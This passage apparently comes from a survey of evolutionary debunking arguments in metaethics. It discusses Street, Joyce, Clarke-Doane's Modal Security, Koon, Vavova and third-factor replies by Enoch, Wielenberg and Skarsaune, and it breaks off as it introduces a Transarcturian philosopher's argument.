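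Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs, although they might happen to be true. In *The Myth of Morality* he went further and argued that they are probably false. If we know that John would suspect Sally whatever she did, and we have separate evidence that she is unlikely to mean him harm, we can conclude that his suspicion is probably false. For morality, Joyce's separate evidence is a version of Harman's argument that we do not need moral facts to explain our observations. Berker finds this disappointing, because if Harman's argument shows that there are no moral facts, Joyce does not need to appeal to evolution. Joyce was more cautious in the later *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals* (2013), where he describes the most promising debunking argument as a modest attempt to shift the burden of proof.

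### Sinclair's criticism

Sinclair grants for the sake of argument that we can explain all our moral beliefs without assuming that they are true, and asks why that would make them unjustified. Not every belief we can explain in this way is unjustified. We are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though tomorrow's sunrise does not explain why we believe it today.

He then offers the debunker a better principle. Perhaps beliefs about a subject are unjustified if we can explain them without assuming their truth and have no plausible account of how the truth *could* help to explain them. This would explain why Joyce's Napoleon pill is disturbing, since nothing Napoleon did could have influenced your belief through the pill.

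Sinclair replies that we must assume something about the subject to judge whether there is such an account. If you learn that a pill gave you the concept of an X but don't know what an X is, you cannot conclude that your beliefs about Xs have no connection with the truth, because Xs might be ingredients of the pill. In Joyce's example, we assume that Napoleon was a man who had nothing to do with the pill.

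The dispute is about how much we may assume. When we explain how people know about boulders, we assume much of what we already believe, such as that we have bodies and eyes and that boulders exist. We allow fewer assumptions to a friend who says she can communicate with ghosts. She may tell us what kind of thing a ghost would be, but not assume that her aunt's ghost lives in the attic. If we treat morality like boulders, a realist may assume that goodness has something to do with meeting human needs. People who judge what is good by attending to human needs are then responding to moral truth, which begins to supply the account that Joyce says is missing.

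Joyce objects that utilitarians find only the utilitarian account believable and Kantians only the Kantian one, so no one should be shocked if they are all mistaken. Sinclair answers that a realist can begin without a complete moral theory, just as people could study how eyes work without a complete physics. The realist can start with a few rough assumptions and correct them along the way.

Joyce could insist that we treat morality like ghosts, but he would need a reason. He might say that people disagree too much about morality, or that moral properties are too strange to exist. Sinclair thinks that if these reasons are good, they undermine moral belief on their own and the evolutionary argument is redundant, and that if they are not, the argument is ineffective. This seems too quick, because disagreement might weaken our confidence in our moral assumptions without being enough to make us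 give them up, and learning where they came from might then give us enough reason to. But evolution would then be one consideration among several, which fits Joyce's later talk of shifting the burden of proof better than his claim that the genealogy leaves us with no grounds at all.

### Are beliefs or realism the target?

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, reads Street and Joyce as arguing for the same conditional claim: if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified. Shafer-Landau reconstructs the debunkers' argument similarly and adds that it does not by itself refute realism. A realist could accept it and become a sceptic. Berker likewise says Street has shown at most that either antirealism or scepticism is true.

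Street rejects scepticism and therefore realism, whereas Joyce accepts the sceptical conclusion. Joyce does not believe in moral facts, so he is not a realist, but he thinks moral claims purport to describe demands that hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. In his view, someone who made these demands depend on our attitudes would no longer be talking about morality. Sinclair replies that ordinary people also take some of their moral judgments to be justified, and that we would hardly recognise a community as having a morality if its members did not. If ordinary usage is the evidence, it supports keeping the assumption that some moral judgments are justified as much as the assumption that moral demands are independent of our attitudes.

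Clarke-Doane thinks Street draws the wrong conclusion. Suppose someone tells us about a new species of bird, and we then discover that he told us only because he is a pathological liar. We should give up our beliefs about the new species. It would be absurd to keep them and conclude that facts about the bird depend on what we believe. Likewise, if learning where our moral beliefs came from undermines anything, it seems that it should undermine those beliefs rather than realism.

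Street could reply that the cases differ because we can easily give up a few beliefs about a bird, but hardly anyone can seriously stop believing that torture is wrong. This is not enough, because a belief can be hard to give up and still be unjustified. Her case would be stronger if she found a subject where an inference like hers is clearly right. Suppose a philosopher thinks that English words have correct meanings that do not depend on how anyone uses them. Children learn what "dog" means by copying the people around them, so on his theory it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they learned the correct meaning. We would reject his theory and go on thinking that children know what "dog" means.

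We respond differently in the two cases because we already have good reason to think that the meanings of words depend on us and that facts about birds do not. Street therefore needs some reason, apart from the dilemma, to think that moral truth could depend on our attitudes. She also has to answer Berker's point that antirealism seems to imply that a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants to torture people for fun has conclusive reason to do it. Street devoted a 2009 paper to arguing that this implication is easier to accept than it looks. Anyone who is more certain that Caligula has no such reason than that steps 1 to 5 are all true can reasonably remain a realist and look for the mistake in one of those steps.

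## When does learning a belief's origin undermine it?

The mistake in debunking arguments may lie in the step from where our moral beliefs came from to the claim that they have lost their support. Some origins clearly do discredit a belief. Shafer-Landau imagines someone who tells you that the oceans contain exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish. You have no idea how many there are, but you can dismiss his figure once you learn that he simply assumed it was the same as the American trade deficit for 2011. By contrast, a woman may believe what she does about chemistry only because she liked her chemistry teacher and kept going to class, and this doesn't undermine her beliefs. Debunkers need a principle that separates origins that discredit a belief from those that don't, and that puts the origins of moral beliefs in the first group.

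Clarke-Doane finds a candidate in Street's talk of coincidence and calls it the Necessity Assumption: if the explanation of our having certain beliefs does not imply that they are true, then their truth would be a coincidence. The evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs does not imply that they are true, so their truth would be a coincidence, and by Field's principle we should give them up.

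As it stands, the assumption would undermine too many beliefs, including our belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Explanationists, who want to keep the general idea, usually allow a belief to be connected to a fact by a shared explanation. The earth's rotation explains both tomorrow's sunrise and the past sunrises on which we base our belief. Explanationists have not agreed on an exact principle. Their opponents, the modalists, think what matters is whether we would have been wrong, or could easily have been wrong, in other circumstances.

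### Sensitivity and safety

Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, give exact versions of the two ideas that modalists use:

- Our belief that P is **sensitive** if, had P been false, we would not still have believed P, had we used the method we actually used to settle whether P.
- Our belief that P is **safe** if we could not easily have had a false belief about P, or about anything similar enough to P, using the method we actually used.

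In the earlier example of the wall under red lamps, suppose the wall really is red and the woman looking at it does not know about the lamps. If it had been white, she would still have believed it was red, so her belief is not sensitive. Her belief is safe if she could not easily have been wrong. If the decorator tossed a coin to choose between red and white paint, the woman could easily have been wrong, so her belief is unsafe. But suppose the building belongs to a club that has always painted all its walls red and would never consider another color. She could not easily have met a white wall there, so her belief is safe. It is still insensitive, because sensitivity depends on what she would have believed about a white wall, however unlikely she was to meet one.

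The definitions mention methods because of an example from Robert Nozick. A grandmother sees her grandson and can tell that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. Yet she seems to know he is well, because she is looking at him. The definition gives the right result because it applies only to cases where she still judges by looking, and if she had looked at him when he was ill, she would not have believed he was well.

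Safety covers similar propositions as well as the one believed, because a faulty method can reliably give the right answer to a single question. A man works out tips using a faulty rule that happens to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. The rule always gives that answer, and the right answer could not have been different, so he could not easily have gone wrong about this bill. His belief is still unsafe, because the same rule would have misled him about other bills.

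### Why basic moral beliefs seem to pass both tests

Most realists think that if it is wrong to cause agony for fun, this is a necessary truth. Our belief that it is wrong is sensitive if we would not still have held it had it been false. On the standard account of such conditionals, we consider the possible situations where the belief is false and check whether people still hold it in those most like the actual one. But a necessarily true belief is false in no possible situation, so the conditional counts as true by default and the belief is trivially sensitive. A man who believes that 7,919 is prime because he read it in a fortune cookie has a sensitive belief for the same reason, so passing this test does little to support a belief in a necessary truth.

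A debunker may insist that we can make sense of the impossible supposition, and that even if causing agony for fun had been all right, we would still have thought it wrong. Clarke-Doane replies that we could say the same of beliefs that nobody proposes to abandon. If atoms arranged in the shape of a chair had somehow failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed that they did. If this is no reason to doubt that we are sitting on chairs, the debunker's claim about agony is no reason to doubt our moral beliefs.

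Contingent moral beliefs are sensitive in a more ordinary way. If Hitler had not been wicked, he would have behaved differently, and we would have noticed.

A belief is unsafe if the facts could easily have been different while we went on believing the same thing, or if we could easily have believed something different while the facts stayed the same. The first is impossible here because the facts are necessary. The debunker's own explanation seems to rule out the second, because if selection was bound to make us think that parents owe more to their own children, we could not easily have thought otherwise. So if the belief is true, it is also safe. Clarke-Doane finds it ironic that the existence of a debunking explanation is some sign that the beliefs are safe if true. Assuming that the beliefs are true does not make the argument circular, since debunkers do not claim to show that our moral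 beliefs are false.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that small changes in our ancestors' genes or surroundings would have left us with very different moral instincts. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, yet chimpanzees are violent and dominated by males, while bonobos are much more peaceful and led by coalitions of females. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River. There were no gorillas south of the river, so bonobos had less need to be aggressive.

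If human morality depended on accidents of this sort, we would have a reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are safe. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept this, but they argue that the reason would come from how easily evolution might have gone differently, and that the fact that moral truths play no part in explaining our beliefs would not strengthen it. The apes are also weak evidence about moral belief, because they differ in behavior. A realist can say that creatures with the needs and temperament of bonobos would have had different duties, so their different beliefs might have been true as well.

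### Modal Security

Clarke-Doane replies to debunkers by combining these observations with a principle he calls Modal Security. According to this principle, information can undermine all our beliefs of a certain kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. Learning that we can explain our moral beliefs without assuming their truth gives us no such reason, so if the principle is right, it does not undermine those beliefs. The same reply is available for any subject where the truths are necessary and we could not easily have had different beliefs.

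The principle fits many familiar cases. The red lamps give the woman reason to think her belief about the wall is insensitive. The pill in Joyce's example gives you reason to think the same of your belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, since you would still have believed it if he had won. If the pill had unpredictably produced either that belief or its opposite, you would have reason to think your belief is unsafe.

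Clarke-Doane and Baras also give a more general argument. Undermining evidence does not show that a belief is false, so it must show that the belief lacks some other important feature. Safety and sensitivity are among the most important such features that epistemologists have identified. If you have no reason to think that your belief is false, that you would have held it even if it were false, or that you could easily have been mistaken, it is hard to see what reason you could have to give it up.

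In *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?*, Schechter (2018) finds neither argument convincing. He thinks the general argument comes close to restating the principle, and that the examples fit other principles too. For instance, the principle Sinclair suggests to debunkers fits the Waterloo pill example just as well.

### Walking upright and the secret society

Schechter offers two counterexamples. In the first, a woman has strong intuitions that certain claims, perhaps in mathematics or ethics, are necessarily true, and she is justified in trusting them. She then learns that they are a side effect of how her ancestors evolved to walk upright. The easiest way for them to do so involved reorganizing the brain, and brains organized this way happen to produce these intuitions and no others. Schechter thinks this discovery should shake her confidence. But it does not suggest that the truths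 might have been different, and if anything it suggests that she could not easily have had other intuitions.

In the second case, someone learns why people believe that water is H2O. A secret society founded in the early 1200s adopted this as a core tenet without evidence, and has since infiltrated every major organization, faked the experiments and spread the belief. Most philosophers think that if water is H2O, it is necessarily H2O, so the belief is trivially sensitive. Schechter says that the discovery does not directly count against the belief's safety either. Yet it seems that anyone who made this discovery should stop believing that water is H2O.

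Clarke-Doane and Baras answer examples of this type by looking more closely at what could easily have happened. In one of their own examples, Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime. He learns that the machine was stuck for the last ten numbers and would have labelled any number prime. All ten were prime, and he could not have been wrong about them. But his beliefs were unsafe, because he could easily have typed in a number that was not prime and wrongly believed that it was.

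This answer works well for the secret society case. People who adopt a chemical doctrine on no evidence could easily have adopted a different one, and the same fakery would have made us believe that one instead.

The case of walking upright is harder, because it is meant to rule out other intuitions. Clarke-Doane and Baras consider a similar case in which Aya's computer would give the same correct answers in every possible situation, but she learns that it has been generating numbers at random. They doubt that the case is coherent. They add that we can describe Aya's method as trusting a random number generator, and people who use this method will often be wrong. They could similarly say that the upright walker trusts intuitions that are a side effect of something irrelevant, which is a bad method in general.

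Nobody knows how to decide which description of a method is the right one. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that some description will always make our moral beliefs unsafe, just as another will make them safe if true. They maintain that merely learning that moral truth plays no part in explaining our moral beliefs gives us no reason to doubt that those beliefs are safe, whichever description we use. But if they can save Modal Security by describing the walker's method as trusting a side effect of her gait, a debunker can describe ours as trusting whatever feelings made our ancestors cooperate, which is not obviously a better method than hers.

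Koon gives an example closer to the moral case. Explorers from Earth meet an alien people, the Transarcturians, who will not enter certain forests. The forests are not dangerous, but the Transarcturians find it obvious that entering them is forbidden, and their philosophers argue about whether the duty to stay out can ever give way to other duties. The explorers work out that the forests once stood on radioactive thorium, which has since decayed into lead. The radiation damaged reproductive cells, and over hundreds of thousands of years selection favored individuals who felt they ought to keep away.

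Koon thinks that once the Transarcturians hear this, they can no longer reasonably believe that the forests are forbidden, at least if they take this to be a fact independent of their attitudes. Yet if their basic belief about the forests is true, it is presumably necessarily true, and selection seems to have made it inevitable that they would hold it. By Clarke-Doane's reasoning, learning the belief's origin should therefore not undermine it. Koon chose aliens so that our own attachments would not affect our verdict. The choice may also make the case too easy, because human readers have no inclination to think the forests forbidden and will probably have decided that the aliens are mistaken before they read about the thorium.

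### How do we know that our moral beliefs are safe?

In *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, Korman and Locke (2023) raise an objection that does not depend on unusual cases. A realist who is asked why she thinks her belief that promises create obligations is safe will say that she could not easily have believed anything else, and that promises necessarily create obligations. The second part of her answer is itself a moral belief. If the evolutionary information undermines all her moral beliefs, it undermines this one too, and she is no longer justified in thinking the first belief safe. Korman and Locke say that "defeat trickles up". Debunkers can therefore agree that evidence undermines a belief only if it also takes away our justification for thinking the belief safe and sensitive, because they think their evidence does that.

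Evidence can undermine a belief without giving us positive reason to think it unsafe or insensitive, though a defender of Modal Security might insist on such a reason. Suppose Abe tells Wanda that worms are insects. She doesn't know whether to trust him, but she believes him after Ben assures her that Abe is reliable. Cas, whom she has excellent reason to trust, then tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda should now give up her belief about worms, even though Cas has only removed her reason to think Abe reliable and hasn't given her any reason to think him unreliable. Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a case like this, and they revise their principle so that evidence can also undermine a belief by undermining the belief that it is safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke point out that the revised principle no longer blocks debunking arguments.

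Their argument removes an obstacle for the debunker but does not show that she is right. They assume that the evolutionary information undermines our moral beliefs, then work out what else it would undermine. Someone who doubts that assumption will want a separate argument for it, and explanationists say that the missing connection between belief and fact is enough to undermine the beliefs. *Debunking epistemic achievement and undermining defeat* (2022) defends a different basis for debunking: if knowledge is a virtuous achievement, new information can undermine a belief without giving any reason to doubt its safety or sensitivity.

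Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that we care about explanatory connections only because beliefs without them are usually unreliable. If you learn that you hallucinated a glass of water, you should stop believing in it because hallucination is a poor guide to where water is. Moral facts, as non-naturalists conceive them, cause nothing, so a missing connection does not indicate unreliability in the same way. This may be right, but you can check for the glass by reaching for it, whereas in ethics we judge our beliefs safe by relying on other moral beliefs, as Korman and Locke's realist does.

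### A thousand heads

Even a safe belief may leave something to explain. Schechter says that safety and sensitivity concern what would happen in other circumstances, whereas the reliability challenge asks why our beliefs actually match the facts. In a 2017 paper that Schechter discusses, Baras answers that we can explain the match by showing that it was highly probable, given the initial conditions. If a truth is necessary, its probability is 1, so

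*Pr*(we believe P, and P is true) = *Pr*(we believe P).

Suppose it is necessarily true that parents owe more to their own children than to other children, and that, given our ancestors' circumstances, there was a 95% chance that people would come to believe this. There was then a 95% chance that they would have a true belief about it. On this account, if our moral beliefs are true, any good explanation of why we hold them also explains why we are right.

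Schechter's first objection is that making something probable is different from explaining it. If you have looked at a great many snowflakes and all had six-fold symmetry, it is highly probable that all snowflakes do, but your observations don't explain why. Baras can answer that his account requires information about initial conditions, and your observations aren't information of that kind.

The second objection does not have this weakness. Suppose someone tosses an apparently fair coin a thousand times and gets heads every time. We can explain each result by how the coin and the air moved, which differed from toss to toss. Together, these facts make a thousand heads all but certain, but we still do not know why the coin came up heads *every* time, as we would if we found that it had heads on both sides. Likewise, we might explain each of our moral beliefs, and see why each moral truth had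 to be true, without understanding why the beliefs and the truths agree.

Baras replies that explaining several facts separately may not explain what follows from them together. He says he needs only the rule that an explanation of a single fact also explains whatever follows from that fact. Schechter answers that Baras does combine two explanations, one of our beliefs and one of the truths. He adds that the rule for single facts also fails. For example, we can explain the one long statement that the first toss was heads, the second was heads, and so on to the thousandth, but we still cannot explain why they were all heads.

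The coin case seems to refute Baras's account of explanation, but it gives the sceptic less support. If you watched the tosses come up heads, you would begin to doubt that the coin was fair, not that it had landed heads. Schechter takes a similar view of the reliability challenge, which he thinks puts pressure on our views as a whole. It is often more sensible to relieve that pressure by giving up the claim that the subject is objective than by giving up the claim that we are right about it. In ethics, however, we have no equivalent of watching the tosses. We can judge whether our moral beliefs match the moral facts only by relying on those beliefs, so scepticism is harder to set aside.

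The match between a realist's moral beliefs and the moral truths is also less surprising if it involves fewer separate matches. If all her moral beliefs follow from two basic principles, the match is more like a coin coming up heads twice than many times in a row.

### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova argues that debunkers face a problem whether or not they let us use our moral beliefs in reply. As her comparison with the optometrist suggests, she thinks a debunker has to give us evidence of error. The fact that selection favored useful beliefs is evidence of error only if useful beliefs and true ones differ.

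If we may not use any moral beliefs, we cannot tell whether selection led us toward the moral truth or away from it, because morality might require exactly what helped our ancestors to reproduce, or the exact opposite. So we have no reason to think that selection led us astray. The debunker may answer that we have no independent reason to think our moral beliefs are right, either. But this is also true of our other faculties, since nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them. Vavova finds the same problem in Street's remark that there are countless consistent sets of values and that ours is unlikely to be the correct one, since there are also countless consistent sets of beliefs about everything else.

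Suppose we may rely on some moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad and that there is more to morality than having descendants. We can then see how selection might have misled us, perhaps by making us too partial to our own group. But we can also use these beliefs to check our other moral beliefs and correct for the bias. Shafer-Landau makes a similar point about debunkers who try to show that evolution has given us moral beliefs we know to be false. If we know which beliefs are false, we can correct them.

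Koon defends the option of using no moral beliefs by relying on calibrationism, the view that we lose our justification for a set of beliefs if the independent evidence suggests, on balance, that our way of forming them is unreliable. Evidence is independent if we can assess it without relying on the ability in question. A realist whose moral judgment is in question therefore cannot defend it by appealing to her moral judgment that pain is bad, just as an astrologer cannot defend her horoscopes by consulting the stars.

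Koon then argues that we can have evidence of our own unreliability about a subject without assuming anything about it. In one example, a child called Madeleine hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on television and asks her father whether she is any good at detecting such fields. He says no. She still has no idea what they are, but she now has good reason not to trust her judgment about them. Koon also imagines learning that aliens implanted our moral instincts at birth, either to make us obedient or at random as part of an experiment.

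These last two cases differ in whether we need to know anything about morality to estimate the chance that our moral code is correct. Suppose the aliens drew one of twenty incompatible codes from a hat, giving each an equal chance. At most one of the codes is correct, so the chance that we got it is at most 1 in 20, whatever morality requires. If they instead chose a code to make us obedient, the chance that it is correct depends on how likely it is that morality requires obedience to aliens. Koon says that we should suspend judgment about whether it does, and give that hypothesis no more weight than any other specific one. But this approach treats all conceivable moralities alike, as Street does, and it would count against any moral code that anyone started from.

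Vavova's dilemma is therefore a serious problem for a debunker who relies only on the fact that selection favored cooperation, but less of one for a debunker who can show that our morality was largely an accident. Natural selection is far from random, though. Almost any species with helpless young will tend to look after them, so accidents of evolution give us more reason to doubt our views about how much we owe to strangers than to doubt our belief that parents should feed their children.

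### Does the argument undermine itself?

The debunker's argument needs a principle about when beliefs lose their justification, and our sense of what justifies a belief evolved too. Versions of this objection appear in work by Vavova, Berker, and Levy and Levy. Koon sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the debunking argument undermines our moral beliefs, understood as realists understand them.
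2. It then also undermines our beliefs about what justifies a belief, understood in the same way.
3. So we should not accept the principle about justification on which the argument relies.
4. If we should not accept that principle, the argument does not undermine our moral beliefs.

The argument would then fail even on the supposition that it succeeds.

Koon notes that step 2 has little empirical support so far, because we know much less about how norms of evidence evolved than about how morality did, but this could change. Selection may have favored a norm such as trusting what others say because it helped our ancestors learn about their surroundings, or because it helped a tribe agree. On either hypothesis, selection did not favor the norm for being a true claim about justification.

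Koon mainly objects to step 4. In a hypothetical case, Eric has just made up his mind about several hard moral questions when he learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all normative reasoning, including reasoning about evidence. He concludes that he should suspend judgment on those questions. By the logic of step 4, he could then reason that because the drug has also impaired his judgment about evidence, he cannot trust this conclusion and may keep his new moral views. This would be absurd. If Eric can trust neither his moral judgment nor his judgment about evidence, he has more reason to suspend judgment, and he should do so about both.

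This is a good reply to anyone who hopes the objection will restore our moral beliefs to good standing, but it is less help to a debunker who wants to establish a conclusion. Koon has to stipulate that the drug leaves Eric able to understand the label's description of its effects. If evolution had distorted our judgment about evidence in general, we would have no trustworthy equivalent of the label, since we use that judgment to assess the evidence about evolution. We would also have to doubt science, which debunkers want to leave alone.

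Koon has another answer for debunkers who are not realists about justification. If facts about what justifies a belief depend on our own attitudes and practices, we can explain how we come to know them, and the debunker can keep her principle. Street can give this answer because she is a constructivist about reasons for belief as well as reasons for action, while Joyce has not taken a position. Koon concedes that realism about morality and realism about justification are probably either both true or both false. A philosopher who is sure that some evidence is better than other evidence, regardless of anyone's attitudes, therefore has a reason independent of ethics to doubt the debunker's principle.

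## Third-factor explanations of the match between evolved beliefs and moral facts

A realist may accept that the match between moral beliefs and moral facts needs explaining, and try to explain it. We usually explain a match by showing that one thing causes the other or consists in it, but a non-naturalist cannot say that moral beliefs and moral facts are related in either way. Two things can also match because a third is responsible for both. For example, a drop in air pressure causes both a barometer's fall and the storm that follows, though neither causes the other. In a third-factor explanation of moral belief, the third thing is a natural fact that causes us to hold a moral belief and also makes that belief true.

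Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, gives a simple third-factor explanation using Harman's example of a burning cat. The fire causes the cat pain. The pain makes burning the cat wrong, and it also leads someone who sees the fire to believe that burning the cat is wrong. The belief and the wrongness agree because both depend on the pain, although neither affects the other. Killoren calls this view moral occasionalism, after the early modern philosophers who thought that minds and the world never interact and agree only because God coordinates them.

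When someone hurts a cat for fun, the cat's pain causes us to believe that the act is wrong. The pain also makes the act wrong, but it does so through a moral principle, such as that it is wrong to cause pain for fun, and not by causing the wrongness. Every third-factor explanation therefore needs a moral premise, which connects the factor to the moral fact, and an empirical premise, which connects the factor to our belief.

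Killoren's version does not explain why people who see a cat in pain think that something wrong is happening rather than something admirable. The three best-known third-factor explanations appeal to evolution to answer such questions.

### Survival

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, proposed the first of them, and he developed it in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). His moral premise is that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, illustrate this kind of explanation with the belief that it is good to feed one's children. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

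1. Survival is at least somewhat good. (moral)
2. Whatever promotes survival is good to that extent. (moral)
3. Feeding your children helps them survive. (empirical)
4. People who think it is good to feed their children are more likely to do it, so selection favored people who thought so. (empirical)
5. So it is no accident that people think feeding their children is good and that it is good.

The third factor is the fact in step 3 that food keeps children alive. Enoch can agree with Street that selection shaped our values and that it did not favor any judgment because it was true. He rejects only her claim that a realist who thinks selection and moral truth are related must accept the tracking account.

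According to a summary of his paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), Enoch also thinks the match is not very striking, since no realist believes that people are always right about morality. Selection only has to give us a rough starting point, which we can improve by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. Survival also need not be good for its own sake. It may be good because other good things depend on it, and perhaps only the survival of creatures like us is good, since the survival of a thoroughly evil creature might be bad.

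Enoch thinks realism would be less plausible, but not refuted, if realists could not explain the match, because some facts may have no explanation. Realists could make up for the lost plausibility with other arguments, such as Enoch's separate argument that deliberation commits us to normative truths.

### Rights

Erik Wielenberg's explanation, also from 2010, concerns the belief that one has rights. To believe this, a person needs fairly sophisticated cognitive faculties, because she must think about herself and about what others may do to her. Wielenberg's moral premise is that anyone with such faculties has rights. His empirical premise is that these faculties, which evolution gave us, also produce the belief that we have rights. If both premises are true, nobody can be wrong in believing that she has rights, much as nobody can be wrong in believing that she can think.

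Wielenberg's explanation connects moral beliefs to moral facts more tightly than Enoch's, but it covers fewer beliefs. A feudal lord who believes he has a right to his serfs' labor has the faculties that Wielenberg treats as sufficient for having rights, so he has some rights. But the explanation doesn't show that he has that one, or that he would be right about who else has rights. It also leaves open whether newborn babies have rights, because it doesn't require the faculties to be necessary for having them.

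Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* objects to Wielenberg's moral premise that rights are connected with certain cognitive faculties. Wielenberg points to wide agreement on this premise, but a determined debunker will say that evolution produced the agreement too. When Bertrand Russell appealed to wide agreement about morality, George Santayana answered that such agreement is little more than the "inevitable and hygienic bias" of one kind of animal.

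### Pleasure and pain

Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism* (2011), starts from an evaluative premise he labels P, that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the person who feels it. His empirical premise is that selection led us to value things by making us enjoy them. People pursue what they enjoy, so our ancestors left more descendants if they enjoyed nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and good standing in the group. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If P is true, the things selection made us enjoy are usually good because we enjoy them, so our judgments that they are good are usually true.

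On this account, selection made food pleasant, which both made eating good for our ancestors and led them to think it was good, rather than helping them notice that it was good already. That pleasure is good is supposed to be true independently of evolution, so our beliefs would still have matched the moral facts if evolution had gone differently. If our ancestors had somehow benefited from enjoying screaming at purple things, then doing so would have been good for us, and we would have thought it was.

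Skarsaune argues, without asserting P, that realism has no unacceptable consequences whether P is true or false. If P is true, selection has pushed many of our beliefs toward the truth. If P is false, many or most of our evaluative beliefs are false, whatever evolution had to do with them. We would be wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take aspirin, that root-canal surgery is better with an anesthetic, or that army cooks should try to make the food tasty. In that case everyone, realist or not, should say that we would be badly mistaken.

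The word "for" in P limits which moral beliefs the explanation covers. A mother enjoys seeing her child thrive, so P implies that the child's thriving is good for *her*. She also believes that she ought to look after the child for the child's own sake, but P doesn't imply that this belief is true. Skarsaune's explanation of beliefs about one's own good is relevant to Street's dilemma, which covers all evaluative beliefs. But a moral realist also needs the premise that other people's pleasure and pain matter, and an explanation of how we came to be right about that.

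### Street's dilemma about pain

Street anticipates that realists will appeal to pain. Selection made us feel pain when something damages our bodies, and pain seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. She answers with a second dilemma, about whether a sensation can be pain if the creature feeling it has no inclination, even an unreflective one, to avoid or stop it.

Suppose the realist says that it can. Street then describes a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that stops the sensation from bothering him, and later another that makes him enjoy it. He still has reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk. But it is implausible that a sensation he now enjoys itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. A realist who insists that it does also faces the original dilemma again. Creatures that enjoyed the feeling of their bones breaking would have left few descendants, so we would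 have come to think such sensations bad whether or not they were.

The realist may instead say that a sensation is a pain only when the creature is inclined to avoid it. Street thinks this gives up realism about pain, because the badness of pain then depends on the creature's own evaluative attitude to the sensation. She finds some support for this view of pain in patients who report, after certain drugs or operations, that they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it.

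Skarsaune replies that Street conflates four states: disliking a sensation, feeling moved to stop it, believing that there is a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. Pain can't require either belief, since animals without concepts feel pain. It may well require dislike, but realists never denied that. Derek Parfit, a firm realist, thought that disliking a sensation is part of what makes it painful. Skarsaune therefore suggests defining realism as the view that evaluative facts do not depend on our beliefs or judgments.

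This reply seems right, and Street's own account of realism helps to show why. She allows realists to say that Hitler's depravity depended on what Hitler valued, as long as the standard by which he was depraved does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. Realists can likewise say that a toothache is bad because the sufferer dislikes it, and that the principle that disliked sensations are bad for those who have them is true whether or not anyone accepts it. If a stoic hates his toothache but sincerely judges, even after long reflection, that it is not bad for him at all, a realist can say he is mistaken. On the constructivist view that Street uses as her example of antirealism, he is right if that judgment fits with the rest of his values. Realists who admit that pain involves dislike therefore still disagree with constructivists, so they have not given up realism.

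Street can still ask how we came to accept the principle itself.

### Assuming what is in question

Third-factor theorists rely on a moral premise to answer a challenge to our moral beliefs. Street objected to this in papers of 2008 and 2011, and Korman and Locke, in *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism*, remark that these theorists "seem to unabashedly beg the question". But in *Against Minimalist Responses*, Korman and Locke consider three readings of this charge and reject it on each.

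- If begging the question means relying on a claim that one's opponent disputes, then one conversation with a thoroughgoing sceptic would leave us unable to rely on anything.
- If it means trusting a source without independent evidence that it is reliable, we could never begin to trust any source, because the independent evidence would have to come from another source that we had already checked.
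- If it means using some beliefs to show that those same beliefs are in good order, we could not defend eyesight either, since we have to use our eyes to find out why they are reliable.

Korman and Locke conclude that we are entitled to trust perception, memory and moral judgment until we have a reason not to.

Debunkers usually reply that a cliff helps explain why it was useful to believe in it, whereas the goodness of survival does not explain why it was useful to think survival good. Dogramaci (2022) argues that this asymmetry is an illusion and that, as far as philosophers can tell, evolution is as likely to explain our reliability about morality as our reliability about what we see.

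*Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* states the issue in terms of probability. The debunker claims that our moral beliefs are unlikely to be reliable, given realism and our evolutionary past. The third-factor theorist adds a moral claim, such as that survival is good, and finds that the probability is now fairly high. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our moral beliefs are mostly true if survival is good, and no chance if it is not. Then

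*Pr*(our moral beliefs are mostly true) = 0.8 × *Pr*(survival is good).

Someone who is 95% sure that survival is good should be 76% confident that our moral beliefs are mostly true, while someone who treats it as one of twenty equally likely claims about what is good should be only 4% confident. So the disagreement is about how sure we may be that survival is good once we know why we believe it, and the third-factor explanation does not help to settle that. Similarly, Skarsaune shows that our moral beliefs are reasonably reliable if P is true and unreliable if it is false, but someone who has begun to doubt P will want to know whether it is true.

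Relying on the challenged belief is sometimes clearly wrong. Suppose a man learns that he has taken a drug that gives most people false memories but leaves a few unaffected. He seems to remember a doctor telling him that he is one of the few. If he is, his memory is reliable, but he cannot find out whether he is by trusting that memory. He may rely on memory in general, but not here, because he has a specific reason to doubt it. Whether Enoch may rely on the claim that survival is good depends on whether the evolutionary explanation gives us a similar reason for doubt.

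Street points out that evolutionary theory would have predicted that we would come to believe exactly what realists assert about pain. The same is true of the claim that survival is good. It is hard to name a moral belief that selection had a stronger tendency to produce, whatever the moral facts were. Vavova would answer that this is no evidence of error unless we have some reason to think that what selection favors differs from what is good.

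### Defending a dogma

If the third-factor strategy worked, it might work for beliefs that no one should hold. Take Koon's Transarcturians, who evolved a sense that certain forests are forbidden because thorium once made them dangerous. After the explorers tell them this history, one of their philosophers might argue as follows:

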